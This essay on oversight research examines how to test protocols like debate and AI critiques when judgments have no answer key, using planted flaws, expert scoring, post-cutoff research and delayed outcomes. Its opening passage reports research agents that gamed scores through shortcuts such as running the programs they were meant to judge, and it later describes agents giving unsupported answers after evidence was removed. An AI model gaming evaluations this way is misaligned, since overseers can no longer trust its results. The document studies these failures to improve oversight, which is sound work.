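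The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. They also grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, because some models were right more often. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

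Such shortcuts can pass a test of whether a method carries over to new questions. Wen and colleagues prepared a second set of questions for each subject, separate from the training questions, to catch methods that were too specialised. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the second set. Success on new questions may therefore mean only that the shortcut works there too, and the target judgments would have no correct labels to make it work. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

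### Errors throughout the work

Leike argued in a post that alignment research can make a lot of progress on measurable problems. Laboratories can measure weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered, and the behaviour of current models with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. For other problems, researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to cheat. Leike also thought that decisions based on taste took up only a small fraction of researchers' time. One reader replied that anyone can compute the gap recovered, but it does not capture the hard problem it is meant to represent.

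In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, while research by copies of one model lacks this protection. Suppose five independent groups study a question and each gets it wrong 20% of the time. A majority will be wrong together only about 6% of the time. Five copies of a model that share every mistake will all be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

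Wen and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Giving them different directions fixed that, but the researchers could see the problem because they had a score.

Pfau also said that crisp work involves many fuzzy judgments. A model that writes a code base also decides how to structure it, which results to plot and which patterns to mention. A test can confirm that the code runs, but it doesn't cover those choices, and there are too many for anyone to check them all. Pfau expected these judgments to get worse once models work beyond what people can do, because there will be fewer human examples to learn from. For instance, models now learn how to explain a proof well from people's explanations of their own proofs.

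Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice the errors and adjust their instructions. He replied that most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. On worsening judgment, he said that an automated researcher only has to match people to be useful, and that laboratories can collect examples from their own researchers. He accepted that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the weakest points in the plan.

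Much of the disagreement over small judgments is about how many of them matter. Suppose a project involves 100, and a model gets each one wrong 2% of the time. If all of them matter, the chance of at least one damaging error is 87%. If only five matter, it is about 10%. Neither side offered an estimate of how many matter, but researchers could make one by changing individual judgments in finished projects and seeing how often the conclusion changes.

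Pfau answered that he worried less about models judging badly than about their taste becoming impossible to follow. A model that reads and writes many papers' worth of work in a week will pick up rules of thumb that it can't easily explain. People would then have to let those rules steer the research or give up much of the model's speed. Leike's answer is strongest while people can still read the work and see what went wrong, and both seem to expect that period to end.

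### Which research each case fits

Carlsmith's three classes of research help show where each side is right. Number-go-up work, such as reducing how often a model cheats on tests, depends little on whether results carry over to judgments nobody can check, though it does assume that the number reflects what developers care about.

The optimists' case is strongest for normal science, which is also where Hubinger's argument from history applies. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, because experiments expose mistakes and mathematics can rule others out. He expects much alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. Companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to solve similar problems, and alignment researchers could use their solutions, though these may come too late if AI progress speeds up sharply.

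Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected many scientific errors, but point out that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. They think it would work badly for a safety assessment, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the assessment was too optimistic.

The case against carry-over is strongest for conceptual research, such as working out how an AI system might become dangerous or choosing an overall strategy. People think and argue about such questions, but they don't see the answer afterwards and often go on disagreeing. Carlsmith doubts that splitting up the work or staging debates would help much on the hardest questions, and gives the example of a large team of average online workers evaluating a new result in string theory.

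Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the oversight of conceptual work. This would partly involve testing oversight protocols in subjects where the truth is easier to find and hoping that the lessons generalise. Some conceptual questions will also become testable, as ideas about deceptive models did when the models improved. The lessons would then have to generalise to fewer questions, but these would still include any that nobody can test before a decision is due. Carlsmith accepts that even a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into one estimate of risk.

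### Why checkable tasks might understate a protocol

The objections so far suggest that results on checkable tasks are too good, but a ceiling effect can bias them downward when judges start with little room to improve. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 5.5 points from 84.9%, and people's by 16.3 points from 41.3%. The gain in points was three times as large for people, but debate removed 36% of the model's errors and only 28% of the people's.

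If a model like GPT-5.2 got half of a laboratory's target judgments wrong, and debate removed the same 36% of its errors there, the uplift would be about 18 points instead of 5.5. The laboratory would still be assuming that the share of errors removed carries over. Scores on checkable tasks can't show whether that share or the point gain better predicts uplift on the target judgments. Reporting both would at least make clear when an uplift is small because the baseline is high.

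Memorised answers and the lack of credit for withholding a verdict, which erased protocol B's lead over protocol A, can also hide benefits. Questions with answer keys tend to be short, and a trivia question has no parts for debaters to split. This last reason is plausible, but confirming it would require experiments on longer questions.

Leike's post gives another reason. His team spent much of 2025 on oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with labels do not benefit from reasoning. For example, people may decide almost at once which of two chat replies they prefer, so a debate about the replies would add little. Judging whether a safety result will hold for a more capable model could benefit from days of thought, so a protocol that failed on chat replies might still help with it.

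Leike's guess makes it easy to keep believing in a protocol that has failed its tests, but the same failure would occur if oversight methods worked badly on fuzzy questions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people much longer to think about each labelled fuzzy task, without the protocol. If the extra time raises their accuracy and the protocol does not, Leike's explanation does not hold for that task.

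## How can a judgment be scored when nobody can check it at the time?

Researchers have several ways to get an answer key for judgments that overseers can't check at the time. These methods all extend testing to harder judgments than exam questions, but each still favours some judgments over others.

### Experts who know more than the overseer

As in sandwiching, specialists can supply the answer key for work that the participants can't judge. Medicine suits this design. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists assessed complicated cases with help from a language model called AMIE. They reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up claims. AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only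 hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so counting the rest would take someone who knows more than they do.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long worked solutions to hard questions in medicine, science, mathematics, coding, law and Lojban. Specialists marked solutions as correct or flawed, described the errors, and judged which items were unambiguous enough to use. In one medical dataset, 222 of 319 items passed, and in the Lojban dataset, 120 of 192 did. Leaving out the others was sensible, because a score means little if specialists dispute the answer key. But a hospital supervisor also has to judge ambiguous cases, which the test leaves out.

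Another limit is that specialists can provide a key only while they know more than the model that a laboratory wants to oversee. For 80% of the flawed solutions in the same medical dataset, the best model named the error that the specialists had described, compared with 34% for a clinician working alone. Recchia and colleagues think that several clinicians together might have done better. On Lojban, the best model and the expert both scored about 87%. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected that at some point there would be nobody left to pay for better labels.

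An expert-scored test therefore measures whether a protocol can raise a novice to the level of an existing expert. A laboratory that needs to raise its best experts above their own level has to assume the protocol also works for them.

### Planting a flaw in a real answer

Leike's preferred design, which he credited to his colleague William Saunders, works without an expert or a list of correct answers. Researchers take a real request to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply, then damage the reply, for instance by adding a bug to a program. They know the new version is worse, even if they don't know how good the original was.

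Each participant sees only one of the two versions, chosen at random, and judges it either alone or with help from a protocol. The participant tries to tell whether it is the original or the damaged version, or tries to find the flaw that the researchers planted. Finding the flaw is the better task because the original may have faults of its own, and a participant who rejects it for a real fault has not made a mistake.

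*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from Leike's group, used an early version of this approach. Readers who saw a model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries written by models and by people. In summaries that people had deliberately made misleading, readers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to computer code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. CriticGPT, a critic the team trained, caught many more of the inserted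 bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes per program.

#### The audience's objection

When Leike presented the design, an audience member objected that an overseer might detect the tampering. Editing a reply can change its style or statistics, and an assistant might notice that without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that this was a real problem, because a participant could ask the assistant whether a reply looked like one that somebody had told an AI to spoil, and the assistant might be able to tell. He said the flaws should resemble natural ones, but removing every giveaway could be quite difficult, and nobody knew how much it would matter in practice.

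McAleese and colleagues trained models to guess whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size, so a larger assistant might learn to spot the edits. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced programmers looked at buggy code and tried to tell whether each bug was natural or planted.

Another listener suspected that the flaws planted in the summaries were easier to find than the flaws the model made itself. Leike replied that people may well plant flaws that are easy to find. He suggested having AI systems plant subtler ones, or throwing out the flaws that people find easily.

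Throwing out easy flaws also creates a selection effect. Suppose researchers plant 100 flaws, and everybody finds 50 of them with or without help. Of the other 50, people find 10 alone and 25 with critiques. Over all 100 flaws, critiques raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, an uplift of 15 points. If the researchers keep only the 50 hard flaws, the same protocol raises accuracy from 20% to 50%, an uplift of 30 points. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what share of natural flaws are hard to find, and the experiment can't show that.

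#### Planted flaws against natural ones

Researchers can measure part of the difference between inserted and naturally occurring flaws by running the same test on both. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review code for 42 chip designs. Each design had one faulty version with a small automatic change, such as a swapped operator, and another with a real mistake an AI made while trying to write the code. *DataTrace* (2026) asked AI agents to find the cause of faults in data systems, some injected and some taken from real incidents. McAleese and colleagues compared inserted bugs with bugs that human raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output.

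| Test | Planted flaws | Natural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip designs that AI reviewers accepted (Mahmud) | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Data faults that GPT-5 traced to the right cause (*DataTrace*) | 43% | 70% |
| Comparisons in which raters preferred a model's critique to a person's (McAleese and colleagues) | Over 80% | 63% |

In the chip designs, planted flaws were easier to catch than the AI's own mistakes. Mahmud's explanation is that a swapped operator is a single visible change, whereas an AI's own mistake sits inside code written to look right. In the data systems, planted faults were harder for GPT-5 than real ones, though the comparison included only ten real incidents. The three models ranked in the same order on both kinds of fault. Because planted flaws can be easier or harder than real ones, researchers can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

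McAleese and colleagues' natural bugs were easier for people to catch than the planted ones because a person had already caught every natural bug, which is also a form of selection. The team separately ran a critic on ChatGPT replies that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the reply's quality. This shows that some natural flaws go unnoticed, and a collection of caught bugs leaves them out.

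Leike also described a test without planted flaws. People had to say which model-written programs passed a set of hidden checks, without running the code. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Success at finding planted bugs had not clearly carried over to judging whether whole programs worked.

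#### Newer trials

More recently, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested planted flaws on judgments closer to those that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A language model rewrote experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers as proposals, then changed one detail in each so that the experiment no longer supported its claim, for example by giving one method more tuning than its rival. The median proposal had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

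The finished test has 1,858 pairs of proposals. A model sees both proposals in a pair and must pick the sounder one, and it gets credit only if it is right in both orders. A model that guessed would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. When models chose the flawed design, they often did so because it seemed more specific or more conventional. One model chose a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak.

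Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each proposal separately. This is closer to real oversight, where a supervisor usually has no sound version of the proposal for comparison. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it saw the pair. Opus 5 rated the sounder design higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder subset, models also did better when told that one of the designs contained a flaw, which a supervisor would not know. The team therefore describes its main results as optimistic estimates of how reliable models would be in practice.

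People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 of the items and rejected or questioned 44. In most of those cases, they agreed the edit changed the experiment but thought it was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. A planted-flaw trial needs an edit that is definitely worse, so it has to leave out these disputed edits.

Researchers can also plant errors to measure how readily people accept bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because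 the researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong, these figures don't measure how often a real tool would mislead a doctor.

#### Overseers who reject everything

A reviewer who rejects every answer finds every planted flaw. In Mahmud's experiment, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of faulty chip designs but also rejected 58.8% of correct ones. Leike's design accounts for false alarms by showing some participants the undamaged version. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does something similar, giving reviewers one clean copy of each scientific paper and three damaged copies, each with one error of up to four types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, did not measure false alarms.

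In that second study, every system struggled with errors of omission, where something that should be in the paper is missing. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system. The study's greatest stated limitation was that nobody knows how closely these errors resemble those in real papers.

Some errors are hard to plant because they depend on knowledge that isn't in the answer. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, describe a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible database query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The query runs and the arithmetic is right, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. A researcher who didn't know this could not have planted the mistake. Similarly, a researcher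 who hasn't noticed that ten safety papers share an assumption cannot test whether overseers notice it.

### Research finished after the model's training

Finished research can provide an answer key if its results are newer than the model's training data. Researchers give participants the question and the state of the work before the result was known. Participants judge what will happen, with or without a protocol, and the researchers compare their judgments with the published result.

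Bowkis and colleagues suggest several versions. Researchers could give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a half-finished project and compare how well it and people continue the work. They could also have non-experts solve finished problems with help from agents, and vary how the teams check each other's work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more finished research is available for testing models with earlier training cutoffs. But those models are weaker, so a laboratory learns less from them about the systems it most needs to oversee.

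*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. Specialists wrote 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's set-up and measurements and asks for the outcome. The project cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

Models predicted the outcomes of experiments correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they judged the outcome to be. This study tested people and models without an oversight protocol, but researchers could add one to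 the same questions. Even a protocol that only helped people recognise which predictions to trust would be useful.

The selection happens when researchers choose the papers. Sehwag and colleagues accepted only studies with clear procedures and practical results, and left out simulations and purely theoretical work. Their reviewers also removed ambiguous questions. So the test contains none of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, and few experiments with unclear results.

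A test built from published papers leaves out projects that were never published. Researchers are more likely to finish and publish projects with clear results, especially successful ones. Suppose a laboratory starts 100 projects, of which 30 succeed, and publishes 27 of the successes and 14 of the failures. In a test built from those 41 papers, somebody who always predicts success is right 66% of the time, compared with 30% across all 100 projects.

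This can make a harmful protocol look good. Suppose people alone guess at random whether a project will succeed, and are right 50% of the time. A protocol makes them so optimistic that they always predict success. It raises their accuracy by 16 points on the published projects but lowers it by 20 points on all the projects the laboratory started. The laboratory could avoid this by testing on every project it started, but abandoned projects often have no clear result to score.

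Even if a result was published after a model's training cutoff, the model might have learned about it indirectly, from an early talk or a related paper. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) dealt with this by asking models to predict newly reported scores of AI systems immediately after the papers came out, before outside search engines had indexed them. On 79 such results, GPT-5 with web search was off by an average of 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score every time. The same questions may not work for the next generation of models, which may have read the papers.

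Finished safety research also contains no results from the dangerous situations that nobody can safely stage.

### Waiting for events to settle the question

Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by asking about things that haven't happened yet. They write down each question and how they will decide the answer, collect participants' judgments, and wait for the outcome. This works for elections, share prices and the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. If the researchers choose the questions before anybody knows the outcomes, their choice also can't depend on which results get published.

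Predictions about experiments on AI models can be scored quickly because the results can arrive within hours. In *TasteVal* (2026), models read a description of a machine-learning experiment and predict its score. They can also see the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. The prediction error is measured relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change.

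Predicting that an experiment will repeat the last score gives an error of 0.608, and predicting that it will repeat the best score so far gives 0.561. These simple rules do fairly well because most experiments score close to earlier ones. Models have closed half the gap between the first rule's error and the error that no predictor can avoid, and they would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continues. A protocol for judging experiments would need to beat both the simple rules and unaided people. Otherwise its success could be due to the series being easy to continue. The rules don't apply to judgments about a new kind of system, because there are no earlier scores to repeat.

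Researchers choose questions by how soon the answers will be known. A team with a two-year grant will ask about things that happen within two years, such as whether a training method will reduce the next model's cheating on tests. It will probably leave out whether the method will still work on models ten years from now, although that may matter more for the decision at hand.

Suppose a team writes down 200 judgments, and 80 have a clear answer after a year. A protocol shows an uplift of 12 points on those 80. The team at least knows that 60% of its judgments are still unsettled, which it wouldn't know if it had collected only settled questions from the past. But the other 120 are likely to differ from the 80. Some take longer to settle, and others turned out to have no agreed way of deciding the answer.

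Delay also makes the result less useful, because developers may have replaced the model that took part in the protocol by the time the answer key is available. For some judgments, waiting is dangerous. Leike gave the example of whether an AI agent harms somebody during a long task, which he did not want to find out by letting the task run.

### Recording where the error is

A participant can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof fails at its fourth step, but a participant rejects it because of a harmless choice of notation in the second. If the answer key records only that the proof is flawed, researchers will score the participant as correct. A more detailed key also records which step is wrong and why, so researchers can score the reason as well as the verdict.

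To build an answer key, specialists mark and describe the errors in a solution. Participants say whether the solution is flawed and, if so, what is wrong with it. A specialist or a model then compares the participant's description with the key. Recchia and colleagues scored models on both the verdict and the description, using the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*. On one set of hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. A test that scored only verdicts would have made the two look about equally useful as critics.

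The hardest dataset contained arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, and human experts found it in 26%. The experts also agreed with each other less than usual, so some of these arguments may have more than one reasonable diagnosis. A correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice bad reasoning. In safety research, a supervisor might accept a weak argument because its conclusion sounds right.

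Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections of faulty chip designs and found that about 94% identified the real fault. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they attributed the fault to valid code and never mentioned the reset.

Ebadian and colleagues made a similar check on the machine-learning proposals, looking at cases where a model had picked the sounder design in only one of the two orders, which might have been luck. The planted flaw was named in over 86% of the explanations from the more capable models and 75.7% of those from the smaller Haiku 4.5. Most of these correct choices were therefore better founded than the models' inconsistency suggested, which the verdicts alone could not have shown.

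Location keys have their own selection effects, because they can only include errors that have a location. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that an error may become visible several steps after it was introduced. Suppose a plan assumes at step two that a school has 120 pupils when it has 210, and at step six orders an absurdly small amount of food. An overseer who objects to step six has noticed a real problem, but the objection is scored as wrong if the key gives only the first error. In two of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, the task is to find the first error.

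McAleese and colleagues noted that complex bugs in real software can spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain. Omissions and badly combined evidence are harder still. If ten sound papers share an unstated assumption, no single sentence in any of them is the mistake. A researcher who wants an unambiguous answer key will prefer solutions with one clear, localized error, which are also the easiest for a critic to describe and for a judge to confirm.

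Researchers often get such keys by planting the errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge security weaknesses in software, inserted known errors into valid chains of reasoning because no labels existed for errors in reasoning. Such a test has the limits of both location keys and planted flaws.

### What each design can reach

| Design | What it makes checkable | Target judgments it still cannot reach |
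|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring | Open-ended work that specialists can judge and overseers can't | Questions on which specialists disagree, or on which they know less than the model |
| Planted flaws | Whether overseers notice a definite flaw in a real answer | Disputed trade-offs, and kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of planting |
| Research finished after the model's training | Predictions about how a project will turn out | Purely conceptual work, projects that ended without a clear result, and tests too dangerous to run |
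| Delayed outcomes | Forecasts and the results of future experiments | Questions that events never settle, or settle only after the decision |
| Keys that record where the error is | Whether an overseer's reason is right, as well as the verdict | Omissions, and mistakes in combining evidence that have no single location |

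## How should tasks be sampled and results reported?

Some of the judgments researchers care about will have no answer key, whatever method they use to obtain keys. Researchers can count these if they list the target judgments before looking for keys.

Suppose a laboratory logs every research judgment its supervisors make over three months and draws 250 of them at random, because supervisors choosing examples themselves would probably remember the clear-cut ones. Researchers try to score each judgment and record the reason when they can't. They can score 100. Another 100 concern questions whose answers nobody can establish, such as whether a result will hold for a far more capable model. The other 50 concern questions with no determinate answer, such as how much risk a faster release is worth. A test built from checkable tasks can therefore cover at most 40% of this laboratory's judgments.

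Existing benchmarks rarely come with such a record, but outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) reviewed 193 questions that AI agents are supposed to answer by analysing biological data. The supplied data could settle only 22 of them. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

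How good a test's coverage looks depends on the list of categories used to measure it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks covered 85.4% of the skill categories but only 56.5% of the field categories. One task was enough to count a category as covered, so management counted, although it supplied only 1.4% of the examples and 88% of its work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour fields where answers are easy to verify. A laboratory should therefore report how many of its judgments fall in each category, as well as which categories the test covers.

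### Grades of checkability

Researchers can divide the 100 scoreable judgments by how firmly somebody can settle them.

| Grade | What settles the question | Example, about a single research paper | Judgments in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage, a program or a calculation | How many models did the researchers test? | 20 |
| 2 | Specialists, who nearly all agree | Was the comparison between the two methods fair? | 40 |
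| 3 | Specialists, most of whom agree after discussion | Do the results support the main claim? | 40 |
| 4 | Nothing available in time | Will the method work on a far more capable model? | 100 |

The 50 judgments without an answer cannot be placed on this scale. Researchers measure uplift separately in the first three grades and check whether it falls from one grade to the next. Steady uplift gives some reason to expect a benefit in the fourth grade, while falling uplift is a warning that the benefit may not extend that far.

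A question's subject is a poor guide to how far its answer can be checked. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 tasks in which a model predicts which texts people preferred, such as which papers won prizes. It compared a predictor that used only checks a program can run, a second that added criteria written in words, and a third that also learned directly from the texts. Program checks alone captured between 13% and 80% of what the third predictor could, depending on the task. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, checks for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept. Criteria in words, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, did somewhat better.

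Spangher and colleagues' method could help a laboratory grade its own judgments, but it measures agreement with people's choices, which may be wrong. It also needs a large record of past choices.

Researchers should record how hard each answer is for the overseer to check, as well as who can settle whether it is correct, because even tasks with firm answer keys differ in this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of models checking other models' answers, points out that a finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

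Material for the third grade is scarce. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the text and how successfully the critique attacked that target. Researchers could ask overseers, with and without a protocol, which of two critiques is stronger.

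### Two questions about the same paper

Tasks in different grades usually differ in other ways too, as Bowman and colleagues' two datasets did. Researchers can remove most of these differences by asking two questions from different grades about the same material.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method made a model cheat less on three tests. A factual question is which test showed the largest drop in cheating. An interpretive question is whether the experiment shows that the model became more honest or only that it learned to pass these tests. Different overseers answer each question, because working on one could help with the other, but they all get the same paper, assistant and time limit. If uplift is 14 points on the factual questions and 6 on the interpretive ones, the length or subject of the papers can't explain the difference.

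The interpretive question in a pair may still be harder. Researchers should report people's unaided accuracy on each question and, where they can, choose pairs with similar unaided accuracy on both.

The closest real example comes from software. METR (2026) took 296 AI-written fixes for bugs from SWE-bench Verified and compared whether each fix passed the benchmark's automated tests with whether the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would merge it. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

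METR also showed the maintainers human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written fixes was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. It measured the quality of AI work, not the uplift from an oversight protocol, but the same design would work for a protocol.

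Carro and colleagues used a different kind of pairing in their experiments on little-known technologies. Some judges read a debate about one claim, then answered a question about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, about half the gain of other judges who were asked about the debated claim, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Both claims had answer keys, so this shows only how far a benefit spreads to nearby checkable questions.

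### Scoring "I can't tell"

Researchers can keep questions without an answer in the test and score a withheld verdict on them higher than any other. A simple rule gives one point for a right verdict, zero for a withheld verdict, and a penalty for a wrong verdict or for any verdict on a question without an answer.

In the earlier example of 100 judgments, protocol A produced 51 right verdicts and 49 wrong or baseless ones, while protocol B produced 45 and 12. If each right verdict earns one point and there is no penalty for wrong or baseless ones, A wins 51 to 45. If each wrong or baseless verdict loses one point, B wins 33 to 2. The two tie at a penalty of 6 ÷ 37, or about 0.16 points, and B wins at any higher penalty. The laboratory should set the penalty before it sees the results, because the choice can change which protocol wins.

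People who can withhold judgment may not do so often enough. In a check of the questions for *RippleBench* (2025), workers could choose "I don't know". Without the relevant facts, they answered about 47% of questions correctly but chose "I don't know" for only about a quarter. With the facts, they chose it for 1% to 3%. A study of withheld judgment therefore also needs an unaided group, to show whether the protocol changes how often people withhold.

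The scoring rule can also encourage raters to guess. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark on understanding people's intentions, kept all 320 items in its main analysis, including the unclear ones, and ran a separate check on only the answerable ones. But it gave zero to any rater who called a question unanswerable, so guessing could never score worse than admitting that the evidence was missing.

For free-text replies, researchers must also decide how to classify answers such as "probably safe, but I would want another test", which is partly a verdict and partly an abstention. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, annotators sorted 300 replies into full, partial and no abstention, and discussed every disagreement.

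Zhang and Li avoided arguing over which questions have no answer by taking questions that were answerable from the data and removing the evidence from copies of that data. In one case they deleted the gene that was the right answer, and the agent noticed it was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". Agents built on Claude models said in only 35% of such runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer.

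The researchers also made copies in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they both answered correctly and responded properly to both changes on only 41%. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent on the original data and scored highest on the stricter measure, though six agents are too few to establish that the ranking reverses. Letting agents answer that the data were insufficient more than halved the credit they received after the evidence was removed, and did not change their accuracy on the original data.

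Oversight researchers could test whether people judging a debate notice missing evidence. They could delete the passage that settles a question about a story, let the debaters argue from what remains, and count how often judges still pick an answer. This is easier to arrange than a question that has no answer at all.

### Is the fall in uplift real?

Suppose researchers run the three-grade study, giving 150 items in each grade to people using the protocol and 150 to people working alone. Accuracy is close to 70% throughout, and the uplifts are 14, 10 and 6 points. Extending a straight line through these uplifts gives 2 points for the fourth grade.

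Each accuracy figure has some random error. Its standard error, the typical size of that error, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 150) = 0.037, or 3.7 points

An uplift is the difference between two such figures, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 5.3 points. The 8-point fall from 14 to 6 is the difference between two uplifts, so its standard error is √2 times as large again, about 7.5 points. If the protocol helped equally in both grades, a gap of 8 points or more in either direction would still appear more than a quarter of the time.

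To detect a true fall of 8 points reliably, researchers need a smaller error. A fall counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true fall has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The variance of the fall is 4 × 0.21 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of items per arm in each grade, so:

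*n* = 4 × 0.21 × (2.8 ÷ 0.08)² ≈ 1,030

With two arms and three grades, the study needs about 6,180 judgments instead of 900. Detecting a single uplift of 8 points would take only about 515 items per arm. If the true fall were 4 points rather than 8, the study would need four times as many items.

Published human studies are much smaller. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments across all five of their experiments. Recchia and colleagues calculated that the 192 people in their first study would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small difference between assisted people and the model alone, but detecting a fall in uplift requires comparing four groups. METR also had difficulty measuring a trend. It measured the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments precisely, but its evidence that the gap was widening over time weakened when it included only the best models of each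 period.

The calculation also treats every judgment as independent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. The share of defects they resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. With differences that large, 1,030 judgments of the same ten questions are much less informative about a grade than judgments of 1,030 different questions. Giving both arms the same questions helps, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

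Even if the fall is real, the line's prediction of 2 points for the fourth grade is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −14 to 18 points with 150 items per arm, and from about −4 to 8 with 1,030. Both intervals assume that the line continues to the fourth grade.

The trend may not continue to the fourth grade. The grades are in order, but they may not be equally spaced. If the fourth grade is twice as far from the third as the third is from the second, the same line predicts an uplift of −2 points. The protocol may also work differently there. Debate could stop helping when no decisive evidence exists, or do harm by making people feel sure. Uplift could also level off at 6 points if what remains is a general habit of considering both sides. Data from the first three grades cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

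### What to report

The laboratory with 250 logged judgments might publish a table like this one, with invented scores for the three grades.

| Type of judgment | Share of target judgments | People alone | With protocol | Model alone | Uplift | Gain over trusting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 8% | 66% | 80% | 82% | 14 | −2 |
| Grade 2 | 16% | 65% | 75% | 74% | 10 | 1 |
| Grade 3 | 16% | 64% | 70% | 64% | 6 | 6 |
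| Answer that nobody can establish | 40% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
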